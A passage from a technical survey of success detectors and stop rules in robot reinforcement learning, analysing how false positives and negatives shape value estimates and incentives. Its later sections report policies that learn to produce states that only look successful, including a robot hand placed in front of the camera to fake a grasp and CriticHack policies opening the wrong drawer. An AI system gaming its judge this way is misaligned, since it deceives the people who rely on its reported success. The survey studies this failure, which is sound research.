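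A positive verdict may be correct when it is made, but the success may not last, as when the book reaches the shelf and the robot then sweeps the shelf off the table. Some tasks require the success to last. In *VLAW*, a stack of two blocks counts only if it stays upright for a short period, and a book has to be open at the end of the episode. A stop rule can similarly wait after the first positive verdict and end the episode only if the task still looks complete.

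The program also has to control what the robot does during the wait. If the policy keeps acting, it may knock over a stack that would have stood on its own. If the program freezes the arm while the gripper still holds the top block, the gripper may be all that keeps the stack upright. For this task, the gripper should let go and back away before the wait begins.

Waiting makes learning slower too. At 30 steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a one-second wait cuts the value of the success reward by about a quarter, unless the program credits the reward to the step on which the detector first reported success. Waiting also adds uninformative data. Ghasemipour and colleagues end episodes on success because otherwise a significant part of the data would show the robot resting in a finished state.

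### Stopping on predicted steps to the goal

Instead of asking whether the task is complete, Ghasemipour and colleagues have a model predict how many steps remain. They start from PaLI, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, and train it on recordings in which the robot reaches a known goal. For a frame recorded 20 steps before the goal, the correct answer is 20. The model outputs a probability for each possible number of steps, and the program takes the average, d. It ends the episode when

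d ≤ s

where s is a very small number of steps. The episode also ends if it reaches the maximum length or a human operator intervenes. The reward for each step is the fall in d, so the robot gains 5 points if its action reduces the prediction from 20 steps to 15. If its next action raises the prediction to 30, it loses 15.

Ghasemipour and colleagues found this stop rule significantly more reliable than training the model to classify success directly, including when they had little data. They don't explain the difference, but the labels probably contribute. A classifier trained to count only the last frame of a demonstration as a success must treat the nearly identical frame before it as a failure. With step counts, those two frames are labeled 0 and 1 steps remaining, so the target changes gradually.

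Averaging also makes the rule cautious when the model is uncertain. Suppose the model predicts an 80% chance that the robot will finish in 2 steps and a 20% chance that it will drop the peg and need 60. The average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 60 = 13.6 steps. With the threshold s set to 3 steps, the program would stop only if the chance of the 60-step outcome were below about 2%. A classifier with a threshold of 0.8 could accept the same state despite a 20% chance of being wrong.

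The paper shows a two-armed robot trying to insert a peg into a socket. The predicted number of steps falls as the robot approaches the socket, then rises when it drops the peg. In another attempt, the socket starts to slip from the gripper. The slip is barely visible in one wrist camera and invisible in the other views, but the prediction immediately spreads over a range of possible recovery times, which raises the average. These are selected examples, so they show that the model can detect a slip but not how often it does.

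The first example also shows the risk of a loose threshold. The model predicted that the robot was about to finish, but the robot then dropped the peg. A program that stopped as soon as success looked close would have ended the attempt before the drop and counted it as complete. Any value of s above zero carries some of this risk, because the rule acts on a forecast of success.

The training data is another weakness. Every label is the number of steps to a goal that the robot eventually reached, so the data contains no examples of a robot that never finishes. Ghasemipour and colleagues identify failure states missing from the demonstrations as a key problem. If the robot jams the drawer in a way that no demonstrator did, the model still outputs a number, and nothing in its training guarantees that the number will be large.

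The whole system can work on real robots. In a task where an arm pushes coloured blocks around a table, the success rate rose from about 63% to 87% or 88%, while one person supervised three or four robots for about 20 hours. On a new task, pushing a toy banana, it rose from 63% to 85% in about eight hours, although the model's robot training data contained no bananas. These experiments didn't compare stop rules. In the simulated peg task, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so the researchers added a small reward bonus based on the simulator's success condition.

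### Done signals and accumulated progress

*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLAC, a model that assesses progress and completion separately. It compares two images to estimate how much closer the second is to the goal, and this estimate supplies the reward. A separate output, based on a single image, helps determine when the task is complete.

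To train the done signal, Zhai and colleagues label the first 80% of each successful demonstration "not done" and the last 5% "done". They leave the remaining 15% unlabelled because it is hard to tell exactly when each task was completed. In a 100-frame recording of the drawer, frames 81 to 95 would have no label. This avoids many of the wrong labels that Robometer's last-frame rule can produce by counting an open drawer as unfinished until the recording ends.

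But the unlabelled frames are also the ones in which the drawer goes from nearly open to open, which is the change a stop rule has to detect. Training doesn't specify where in those frames the done signal should change, so it may change too early on one task and too late on another. The negatives for this signal are earlier frames from the same successful recording. Zhai and colleagues add mismatched instructions when they train the progress output, but they don't describe doing so for the done signal, so the done signal may be vulnerable to wrong-object failures.

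With VLAC in the training loop, success rates on four real-robot tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes. As with the steps-to-go rule, this result reflects the whole system, so it doesn't show how often the done signal was right.

A program could also ignore the done signal and add up the progress estimates until they reach a threshold such as 0.95. VLAC's training labels express each gain as a share of the remaining work, so the running total p would change by

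(1 − p) × c

where c is VLAC's estimate for the latest pair of images. If the drawer task is 50% complete and c is 0.2, the total rises to 0.6.

Small errors build up in such a total. If the arm is still but the model outputs c = 0.01 on every check, the total after n checks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, the same expression as the chance of a false stop at a 1% error rate. The total reaches 0.39 after 50 checks and passes 0.95 after 299, so the program would classify an untouched drawer as open just before the 300-step limit. Zhai and colleagues guard against this in training by setting c to zero when the pixel difference between the two images is below 1%, but a moving arm can change the image without moving the drawer.

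Progress estimates can also serve as a reward while a robot is in use. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes EVOLVE-VLA as such a system and criticises its learning method as needing too much computation for robots that must react quickly. If such a system also used progress to end attempts, the threshold for stopping would matter as much as whether the score rose or fell.

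A progress estimator can correctly track whether progress is rising or falling but still give inaccurate values. *HELP* (2026) found that, on expert recordings of new tasks, a method based on Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the shape of the progress curve slightly better than the specialised model VLAC-Cut, but its estimates were substantially further from the correct values. That method could rank the frames of a video well but would be hard to use with a fixed stopping threshold. The test was also harder on non-expert attempts, where the robot sometimes lost progress or recovered from a mistake.

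Even accurate progress values may not identify the moment of completion. When the training label is the share of the recording that has passed, a drawer that opens on the sixth of eight frames gets a progress value of 0.75. If another demonstrator stops recording as soon as the drawer opens, the same scene gets a value of 1. A threshold of 0.95 may make the robot wait for the arm to withdraw, while a threshold of 0.75 may stop a different task with a quarter of it left. Robometer avoids this by using a separate success probability to decide when to stop.

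### Stopping an imagined attempt

When a policy practises inside a video model, the video model predicts the results of the robot's actions, and the detector decides whether the predicted images show a finished task. The detector can judge the images correctly and still cause a false stop, because the video may show a drawer opening when the real one would have stayed shut.

Guo and colleagues measured this problem separately from their detector's errors. They gave a video model the actions from 50 real clips in which the robot interacted with an object, then compared each predicted outcome with the real one. After training on expert recordings, the model showed success in 11 of the 20 clips that had really failed. Adding recordings of the policy's own attempts, including failures, reduced that number to one, but increased the number of real successes shown as failures from two to four out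 of 30. A stricter detector threshold would not reliably remove the false successes, because the generated images may show the finished task clearly.

### When a stop returns control to a planner

A false stop does less harm when the robot can continue afterwards. In the study by Hu and colleagues, a positive verdict returned control to a planner, which looked at the scene again and issued the next command. Trials lasted up to two minutes. If the detector wrongly reported that the robot had picked up a banana, the planner could repeat the command.

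This probably helps to explain why corrupting 10% of the verdicts slightly improved performance. If the system made ten checks during a command, a 10% false positive rate would interrupt 65% of commands at least once. But a false stop could just make the planner look at the scene sooner. In a separate experiment with timers, Hu and colleagues found that shorter intervals generally improved performance, while long ones left too little time for tasks with several parts. They recommend intervals of four to eight seconds because consulting the planner more often takes more computation.

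False positives did the most damage at error rates of 30% and 50%, probably because they interrupted the robot too often for the planner to recover. False negatives did less harm, partly because the errors were independent. Even at a 50% error rate, the chance of missing a completed command five times in a row is only 3%. But a real detector that can't see the banana behind the gripper may miss it on all five checks. The robot would then keep carrying out a finished command, as it would with an overly long timer.

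The uncorrupted detector could also use the simulator's internal state, and its instructions defined success partly by contact. An object counted as picked up only if it was touching the gripper and not the table. The FailBench detectors often misjudged contact from images. The uncorrupted detector could also answer "uncertain", which most of the stop rules above don't allow.

The detector's advantage over a timer is uncertain on long tasks. Hu and colleagues report a success rate of 52.4% for the eight-second timer in their comparison of stopping methods, but 58.2% for what seems to be the same set-up in their comparison of memory lengths. If the higher figure is correct, the detector's 57.4% is no improvement. For tasks with indirect instructions, the timer scores 72.6% in both comparisons, so the detector's lead of about eight points is unaffected.

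Hu and colleagues also tried a detector on a real two-armed robot, without simulator data. Over five trials, the robot placed 12 of 15 fruits on the correct plates, compared with 9 of 15 for a simpler system that used a timer. The two systems also differed in their planner, their memory and how they described the scene, so we can't credit the detector with the three extra fruits. Hu and colleagues assumed that delays didn't matter and used scenes that changed only when the robot acted.

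## What a wrong verdict does to the agent's learning

In reinforcement learning, the training program stores a wrong verdict along with the images and actions from the attempt, and the agent keeps learning from it for as long as that record stays in the data. When a false stop only returns control to a planner, the robot can recover a few seconds later.

### How a verdict enters the value estimate

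Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a value estimate V(s), which predicts the discounted reward the agent will collect from state s onwards. After each step, the algorithm calculates a target

y = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

and moves V(s) towards it. Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and d is the terminal flag, which is 1 if the episode has ended for good and 0 otherwise. Using the estimate for one state to update the estimate for another is known as bootstrapping. The flag switches it off at a terminal state, because no reward can follow.

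Suppose the gripper has just closed on the handle of the shut middle drawer, and V puts this new state at 0.60. That is about right if the robot will open the drawer some 50 steps later. With a single reward of 1 for success, the four possible outcomes give these targets:

| Outcome of the step | r | d | Target y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer shut, verdict "not complete" | 0 | 0 | 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.59 |
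| Drawer shut, verdict "complete" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drawer open, verdict "complete" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drawer open, verdict "not complete" | 0 | 0 | 0.99 × the value of what follows |

The false positive produces the same target as a real success, and later updates carry the error back to earlier states. The value of the state one step earlier moves towards 0.99, and the value of a state 40 steps earlier moves towards 0.67, so the policy learns to head for the handle from wherever it starts.

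The false stop also removes the evidence that could correct it. The program resets the scene, so the data contains no record of the robot pulling on the handle after that point. If the detector accepts this pose every time, the agent never gets to pull, and further training in the same set-up won't teach it what pulling does.

An engineer who later spots the false positive has to correct both the stored reward and the flag. If the engineer changes r from 1 to 0 but leaves the flag at 1, the target becomes 0, and the agent learns that gripping the handle is worthless, although it has to grip the handle to open the drawer. Clearing the flag too restores the target of 0.59. The 0.60 used to calculate that target is still only as good as the data from attempts that continued past this pose.

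### Why a time limit does less damage

A step limit also cuts attempts short, but the program can detect when this happens, so it can keep d at 0 and use V(s′) to estimate the rewards that would have followed. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored data.

Pardo and colleagues show the difference in a small grid with a 50-point goal in one corner and a 20-point goal in the opposite corner. The agent loses a point per move, and an attempt lasts at most three steps. An agent that treated the limit as a terminal state always went for the nearer goal. An agent that bootstrapped at the limit learned to go for the 50 points from anywhere on the grid, even from squares too far away to reach them in one attempt. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements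 from bootstrapping at time limits, especially for two simulated walking robots that often reach the limit, and adds that researchers often leave this detail undocumented.

Pardo and colleagues extend the rule to early stops caused by anything outside the environment. A false positive is such a stop, since a shut drawer doesn't end the task. The program would withhold the reward and bootstrap if it could detect the error, but it can't, so it sets the flag. An engineer could still use the rule for doubtful cases. If a score is high enough to end an attempt but too low to count as success, the program can treat the stop as a timeout, with no reward and the flag at 0. A mistake then causes an unnecessary reset and loses some experience, but it doesn't teach the agent that the task is finished.

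Inconsistent verdicts make the estimate an average of conflicting targets. If the detector accepts the gripper-on-handle pose on half of the visits, the targets alternate between 1 and 0.59, and the estimate settles near 0.80. Pardo and colleagues describe the same averaging when an algorithm sometimes treats a state as terminal because time happened to run out there. In another grid task, they found that this fault made large replay buffers harmful because the stored stops reflected the agent's earlier behavior. When the algorithm bootstrapped at the time limit instead, buffer size hardly mattered. A detector that changes during training, like the one in EvoHIL, may cause a related problem, since the buffer can hold stops that an earlier version triggered and the current one would not.

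### What a missed success teaches

After a false negative, the attempt continues, so the cost depends on what happens next. Suppose the detector checks at every step, recognises an open drawer 55% of the time, and makes independent errors. If the robot leaves the drawer open, the open drawer is worth

0.55 / (1 − 0.45 × 0.99) = 0.99

compared with 1 for a perfect detector. The agent loses almost nothing.

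A persistent miss has a larger effect. If the arm blocks the camera's view of the open drawer, the agent gets the reward only when the arm moves away, so it learns to move the arm, which is harmless and may even be useful. But if the detector never recognises a drawer opened from the left, for example, the value of that finished state falls towards zero. A shut drawer can then have a higher value than an open one, because the robot can still open it from the right and collect the reward, so the agent learns to push the drawer shut and start again.

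### When the look-alike pays better

Suppose the agent can spend its attempt in one of two ways. It can try to open the middle drawer, which takes 100 steps. It manages this in 60% of attempts, and the detector recognises 95% of the drawers it opens, so it collects the reward 57% of the time. Or it can go for a look-alike, such as a pose with the gripper on the handle, which takes 40 steps and fools the detector half the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected returns are

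opening the drawer: 0.57 × 0.99⁹⁹ = 0.21

reaching the look-alike: 0.50 × 0.99³⁹ = 0.34

The agent prefers the look-alike, even though the detector rewards it less often. Without discounting, the return would be 0.57 for opening the drawer and 0.50 for the look-alike, so the agent would open the drawer. The preference therefore depends on both the detector's errors and the time saved.

The table shows how often the look-alike would have to fool the detector before the agent preferred it, for several discount factors.

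| Discount factor | Acceptance rate at which the look-alike pays as well |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 2.6% |
| 0.99 | 31% |
| 0.995 | 42% |
| 0.999 | 54% |
| 1 | 57% |

At a discount factor of 0.9, one mistake in a thousand is enough to make a shortcut attractive. Engineers do use values that low. In *Robometer*'s experiments with stored data, its rewards worked best at 0.9, though the agent there received a reward at every step rather than only at the end. When the only reward comes at the end, raising the discount factor is an easy way to make shortcuts less attractive, but it also makes values harder to learn because more distant rewards influence them.

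The calculation assumes that the agent has to choose between the look-alike and the real task. If the look-alike lies on the way to completing the task, as the pose at the handle does, the agent can try for both rewards in one attempt. The detector accepts the pose at step 40 in half of the attempts, and in the others the robot goes on to open the drawer as before. The expected return is 0.34 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.44, more than double the 0.21 from opening the drawer with a detector that ignores the pose. Anyone watching the reward curve would conclude that training was going well, even though the robot now opens the drawer in only 30% of attempts instead of 60%.

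The problem gets worse if the detector's verdict on the pose varies from one check to the next. An agent that keeps its gripper on the handle then gets a new 50% chance of being judged successful at every step. Its expected return rises to 0.67, well above that of any strategy that involves opening the drawer.

### Three ways to pay, three incentives

The examples so far give a single reward at success. It is also common to give a penalty at every step until the attempt stops, or a positive reward for progress at every step. The table compares the discounted return from the start of an attempt under each convention, with a discount factor of 0.99, a constant progress reward of 0.5, and the 300-step limit treated as the end of the attempt.

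| Reward | False stop at step 40 | True stop at step 100 | No stop until step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at success | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0 |
| −1 at every step | −33 | −63 | −95 |
| 0.5 at every step | 17 | 32 | 48 |

The step cost and the single payment can be equivalent. If a verdict of success is the only way to stop and the algorithm bootstraps at the step limit, the return under the step cost is 99 times the return under the single payment, minus 100. The two conventions then rank all policies identically, so the step cost gives the agent no more incentive to seek false positives than the single payment does.

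The single payment and the step cost differ when an attempt can end in other ways. Suppose the program also stops the robot if it knocks the cabinet over. Knocking it over at step 10 brings a return of 0 under the single payment, the same as any other failure. Under the step cost, it brings about −10, which is much better than the −63 for opening the drawer at step 100. The step cost therefore gives the agent a reason to knock the cabinet over as quickly as possible, even if the detector makes no mistakes.

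A positive reward at every step reverses the incentive. If a robot at step 100 has the drawer almost open and receives 0.9 per step for progress, it can collect about 78 more points by holding still until the step limit. Opening the drawer fully ends the episode and gives at most 1 point. A false positive also ends the episode, and the agent loses its future reward, so it learns to avoid whatever triggers the detector, including an open drawer. A false negative benefits the agent, because it keeps receiving reward after opening the drawer. Rewarding only the change in progress, as Ghasemipour and colleagues do using the predicted number of steps to the goal, removes the reward for holding still.

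### The zero that nobody chose

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) trace these incentives to an assumption that researchers usually leave implicit, which is that an agent in effect enters an absorbing state when an episode ends, and that this state gives zero reward forever. They studied adversarial imitation learning, in which, much as in VICE, the agent earns reward by making its behaviour hard for a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell from an expert's. Zero reward is better than continuing if the agent would otherwise earn negative rewards, but worse if it would earn positive ones.

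One common reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's probability that a step came from the expert. This reward is always positive, and Kostrikov and colleagues use a three-state example to show how that can discourage an agent from finishing. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal.

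A fully trained discriminator compares how common each move is in the two sets of behaviour. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps for both, so D is 1/2 and the reward is 0.69. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the looping agent's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The expert never moves back, so that move earns about 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are

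direct route: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

one extra loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

The agent does better by imitating the expert's first move twice than by taking the direct route. The direct route would be better only if the reward for that move were below about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal, and here it is 63%.

The other common reward, log D, has the same form as Singh and colleagues' log p and favours ending early for the same reason. A third version, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. Early in training, however, the discriminator easily identifies the agent's clumsy behaviour, so most rewards are negative and agents commonly learn to end the episode.

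An agent can learn a surprising amount from a reward simply because it is positive. Kostrikov and colleagues gave a simulated hopping robot an untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for everything. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score because it earned reward for every step it stayed upright. Such a score is therefore weak evidence of a learned reward's quality, and the same caution applies to a success detector whose reward scheme already pushes the agent in the right direction.

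Their remedy is to learn a reward for the absorbing state as well. The program adds an "episode over" state to the expert's recordings and to the agent's, and the discriminator scores it like any other. If the last real step earns r and the absorbing state earns a at every step afterwards, the stop is worth

r + γa / (1 − γ)

The targets could use this formula directly, but Kostrikov and colleagues found training much more stable when the algorithm learned the value step by step. They tested this on a simulated arm that had to reach for a block or push one block next to another. With the positive reward and the usual implicit zero for absorbing states, the agent failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. With the learned absorbing reward, it quickly learned to imitate them. The drawback, as *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes, is that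 engineers have to wrap each environment in extra code to supply the additional states.

The same idea would fix a progress reward. If the program credits the agent with 1 per step for ever after success, finishing is worth 100, compared with 90 for staying at a progress of 0.9 for ever. But a false positive would also be worth 100. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, the absorbing state is all zeros apart from a marker that the episode is over, so it looks the same whether the drawer was open or shut. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues more generally that if an agent can end an episode in several ways and only some of them complete the task, a learned absorbing reward doesn't separate them. Such a reward can remove the bias for or against stopping, but the detector still has to judge whether the task was complete when the agent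 stopped.

### Robometer's recipe on a real arm

*Robometer* reports an experiment in which a learned detector supplied the reward and ended the episodes for a physical robot. The arm had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. A pretrained policy, π₀, succeeded in 20% of attempts. π₀ turns random noise into arm movements, and the agent improved its performance by learning which noise to feed in, without changing π₀. Training lasted 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes.

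The reward combined step cost and progress as described earlier, and the episode ended when the success probability exceeded 0.6 or after 240 steps. With the discount factor of 0.995 and a progress estimate that stays at 0.5, an attempt that runs to the limit has a return of about −70, while one that the detector wrongly stops at step 40 has a return of about −17. The recipe therefore works only if the detector makes few such mistakes in states the agent can reach.

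For comparison, the same kind of agent also trained with RoboReward. RoboReward's grades served as the reward, and a grade of 5, the highest, ended the episode. In a second, two-stage task, the agent had to put a toy corn cob in a pot inside the dish rack and then put the lid on. The table gives the verdicts during training on the bowl task and the success rates on both tasks after training.

| Detector | True positives, bowl | False positives, bowl | Success, bowl | Success, corn and lid |
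|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 85% | 70% |
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 | 55% | 20% |

Of RoboReward's 51 positive verdicts, 45 were wrong, mostly because of wrong-object failures. Surprisingly, the policy still improved from 20% to 55% success, probably because the graded rewards gave it useful guidance between the false stops. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the gap on the bowl task is six attempts. The two detectors also supplied different rewards, so the false stops may not explain the whole gap.

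The corn task is better evidence, because the false positives visibly changed the policy's behavior. π₀ tended to drop the corn near the pot instead of in it. RoboReward often gave this a score of 5, which moved the robot on to the second stage, the lid. Excluding the progress reward, the agent lost two points per step in the first stage and one in the second, so moving on saved a point per step wherever the corn was. After training, the robot often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate was still 20%.

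Robometer rarely accepted those drops, but that result comes from one scene, with the bowl. When *CriticHack* retested the recipe on drawers, Robometer accepted most wrong-object failures.

### The case that false positives cost more

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that, in general, false positives do more harm than false negatives. They used vision-language models from 2021 and 2022 to score how similar an agent's behaviour was to a written instruction. The error rates are out of date because the models are old, but the argument about the two kinds of error doesn't depend on the models.

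The agents played three games in which real rewards are rare: a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and a grid world with long sequences of instructions. The similarity score supplied an extra reward for following each step of a walkthrough. When the score came from the simpler of the two models, agents with the extra reward did worse in all three games than agents without it. In the grid world, they scored 12.4 with it and 24.9 without it, while an agent that received its extra reward for exploring new situations scored 55.5. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model rewarded the character for falling off cliffs.

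To compare missing rewards with false ones, Huang and colleagues replaced the model with an artificial one whose mistakes they controlled. One version left out the reward for some subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-off reward of 0.1 for reaching locations scattered over part of the map. Scores fell further with the false rewards than with the missing ones.

They also give a theoretical reason why wrong verdicts could slow learning. An extra reward acts as a forecast of how much reward the agent will eventually get. If an agent seems to have 50 steps left, the forecast at a discount factor of 0.99 is about 0.61. But if it only appeared to complete a subgoal and must go back, it may have 110 steps left, and the correct value is about 0.33. An existing framework for learning from such forecasts puts an upper bound on the gap between the learned policy and the best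 one. A forecast that is too high can raise this bound, but one that is too low doesn't. A higher bound makes slower learning possible but doesn't prove it will happen.

The experiment is less conclusive than it looks because it compares unequal amounts of error. It removed the rewards from 20% of a handful of subgoals but added false rewards to 20% of a map, which has far more locations than there are subgoals. Huang and colleagues also caution that they chose very hard tasks with sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the effect of false positives, and that rewarding partly correct behaviour can sometimes help exploration.

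On the other hand, the false rewards in these games never ended an episode, so an agent that collected one could continue and still find the real reward. An agent can't do that if the success detector also ends the attempt. In this respect, the games understate the harm.

One remedy resembles a strict stop rule. The agent receives a single yes-or-no reward when the similarity score passes a threshold set on correct examples, and the reward shrinks if the model gives it out too often. Giving fewer rewards helped where most of them had been wrong, and scores rose by an average of 67% with one model and 22% with the other. Scores fell in the Minecraft-like game, where the agent still needed the guidance.

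### The case for worrying about false negatives

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, report some of the largest performance losses relevant to missed successes. One set of results seems to show the effect of letting an agent's attempts continue after the task is complete. The table gives success rates with and without the early stop for agents that followed written instructions in a grid world, such as "put the green ball next to the red key".

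| Task | With the early stop | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 99.7% | 63.8% |
| Pick up an object at a described location | 99.2% | 47.3% |
| Put one object next to another | 99.6% | 15.9% |

But the agent, rather than a detector, ended these episodes, using a special "Done" action that appeared at the end of every expert demonstration. The learned reward models judged the whole attempt only after that. The comparison removes the agent's own way of ending an episode. It doesn't add false negatives to a detector's verdicts, so it doesn't measure the effect of a detector that misses 5% or even 50% of successes.

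Żołna and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to data, because an agent that stops when it has finished can fit more attempts into the same number of steps. The timing of the reward may also matter. If an attempt continues long after the ball is in place, the agent has more time to undo its work, and it becomes harder to learn which actions earned the reward. A detector that never recognised success would cause much the same problems on a robot with no other way to stop. The results therefore suggest that persistent misses can harm learning, but they don't show how much occasional misses matter.

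The "false negatives" in the paper's title are the agent's own successful attempts, which the training program labels as failures, as in VICE. To measure the harm, Żołna and colleagues used the true outcome to remove successful attempts from the discriminator's negative examples. The agent still learned only from the discriminator. On the task of going to an object, with the smallest set of demonstrations, the success rate rose from 52.3% to 99.5%. On the hardest task, it rose from 26.9% to 66.7%.

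Since a working system doesn't know the true outcome, they also tried pairing the agent's attempts with the wrong instruction, so that nearly all of them were failures at the stated task. Together with a second model that learned to recognise unfinished demonstrations, this brought the hardest task to 98.2%. RoboReward later used mismatched instructions for a similar purpose. These experiments show that wrong negative labels in the training data can ruin a detector, which is a different problem from a trained detector occasionally missing a success.

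### How the two errors combine

Neither study measures both kinds of error in a detector that gives the reward and ends the episode. In such a system the errors also interact, because a persistent false negative lowers the return from completing the task, so a lower false-positive rate is enough to make the agent prefer a look-alike. In the drawer example, with a discount factor of 0.99, the detector had to accept the look-alike 31% of the time before the agent preferred it. If the detector recognised only half of the open drawers instead of 95%, that threshold would fall to about 16%.

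An engineer who raises the threshold therefore makes the look-alike and the real task less rewarding at the same time, and the agent's preference depends on which falls further. In *VLAW*, Guo and colleagues' threshold of 0.8 cut the share of failures accepted from 44% to 11% and the share of successes accepted from 68% to 45%. Applying these rates to the drawer example, and assuming that the detector judges each outcome only once, gives the following returns:

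| | Opening the drawer | Reaching the look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Direct yes or no | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Threshold of 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The stricter detector misses more than half of the open drawers, and the agent gets less reward for opening them than before. Even so, opening the drawer is now the better choice. The margin is small, and with only 18 failures in the test, it could easily disappear.

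The calculation also uses the detector's average acceptance rate for failures, 11%, as the rate for the look-alike. The rate may be far higher for the failures that a policy learns to repeat.

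## How policies learn to produce states that only look successful

A policy can learn to repeat a failure that its judge mistakes for success, even when the judge is a person. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on the preferences of non-experts who compared pairs of short clips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, one simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see.

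The same thing can happen with a learned detector, and the policy doesn't need any notion of deceiving anyone. The process has four steps:

1. The policy makes many attempts at a task. They vary, partly because training adds randomness to its actions.
2. The detector scores them. Most failures score low, but a few, such as a hand in front of the object, score about as high as a success.
3. The training program makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. It has no way to tell which high scores were mistakes.
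4. The updated policy makes the next batch of attempts, which contains more of the misjudged failures, and the cycle repeats.

A fixed detector's false positive rate can rise during training as the policy learns to produce states that only look successful. VICE counters this by retraining its classifier on the policy's own states.

### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* measures this process in a version of the drawer task. The robot has to open the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer starts partly open, and an attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot opens that drawer more than 20 millimetres further without completing the task. The researchers labelled every attempt from the simulator's record of the joints and contacts, which the reward models never received.

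The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers then trained it for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, using Robometer's success probability at the end of each attempt as the reward. As a control, they trained the same starting policy with the same algorithm, but used the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward. They also tried RoboReward, and Robometer's published recipe with its per-step penalties and early stop. The table shows the changes in percentage points, measured on 512 test attempts per policy.

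| Reward during training | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose by 1.6 points under the ground-truth reward, well within the margin of error of 3.6. They rose in all five Robometer runs, by between 9.2 and 13.5 points. Three more runs with each reward gave similar results. The task, starting policy and algorithm were the same throughout, so the learned reward must have caused the difference.

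Robometer became less reliable as a detector while the policy's success rate rose from 17% to 27%, so anyone tracking only the success rate would have missed the problem. If Robometer's success output accepted 89.4% of wrong-object failures and 1.6% of other failures, as in the drawer attempts described earlier, it would have accepted about 17% of the starting policy's failures and about 32% of the trained policy's.

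The researchers repeated the experiment from a second starting policy, which had already trained against learned rewards. Success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures rose by 3.8 points. They also compared each test attempt before and after training. Across five runs, 302 attempts that had previously failed in other ways became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes turned into wrong-object failures. Training mostly turned attempts that had achieved little into attempts that opened some drawer, rather than making the policy open the upper drawer instead of the middle one.

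Wrong-object failures also increased on a physical robot after Robometer training. The researchers ran the simulation-trained policies from the first experiment, without further training, on a real arm and a cabinet that matched the simulated one in size and position. Over 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after ground-truth training. The success rates were 10.8%, 17.5% and 20.0%, respectively. The gap in wrong-object failures between the two rewards was 14.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 25. These trials test whether behaviour learned in simulation transfers to a real robot, but not how it would develop during training on real camera images.

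### Why Robometer looked accurate

A common measure of a detector is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the first starting policy's attempts, which most engineers would probably accept. It was 0.539, hardly better than guessing, when the only failures included were wrong-object failures.

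The overall figure is a weighted average:

AUROC = λ × (AUROC against wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against other failures)

where λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. The starting policy failed 424 times. In 72 of these attempts it opened the wrong drawer, so λ is 0.17. Against the other 352 failures, in which the robot mostly made little progress, the AUROC was 0.914. The average is 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85. Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76.

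In the second experiment, Robometer tended to rank wrong-object failures above successes. Over 20,992 attempts from the starting and trained policies, its AUROC was 0.813 overall but 0.372 against wrong-object failures. In 13 of the 16 attempts it scored highest, the policy had opened the wrong drawer.

To find out why, the researchers gave Robometer the same images with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average score for attempts that had opened the middle drawer fell from 0.68 to 0.01, so the instruction does affect the score. But with "open the top drawer", those attempts scored 0.75, while attempts that had opened the top drawer scored only 0.60. Robometer distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but doesn't reliably distinguish one drawer from another. RoboReward made the same mistake by a smaller margin, scoring the middle-drawer attempts 4.91 out of 5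 and the top-drawer attempts 4.83.

### Which outcomes become more common

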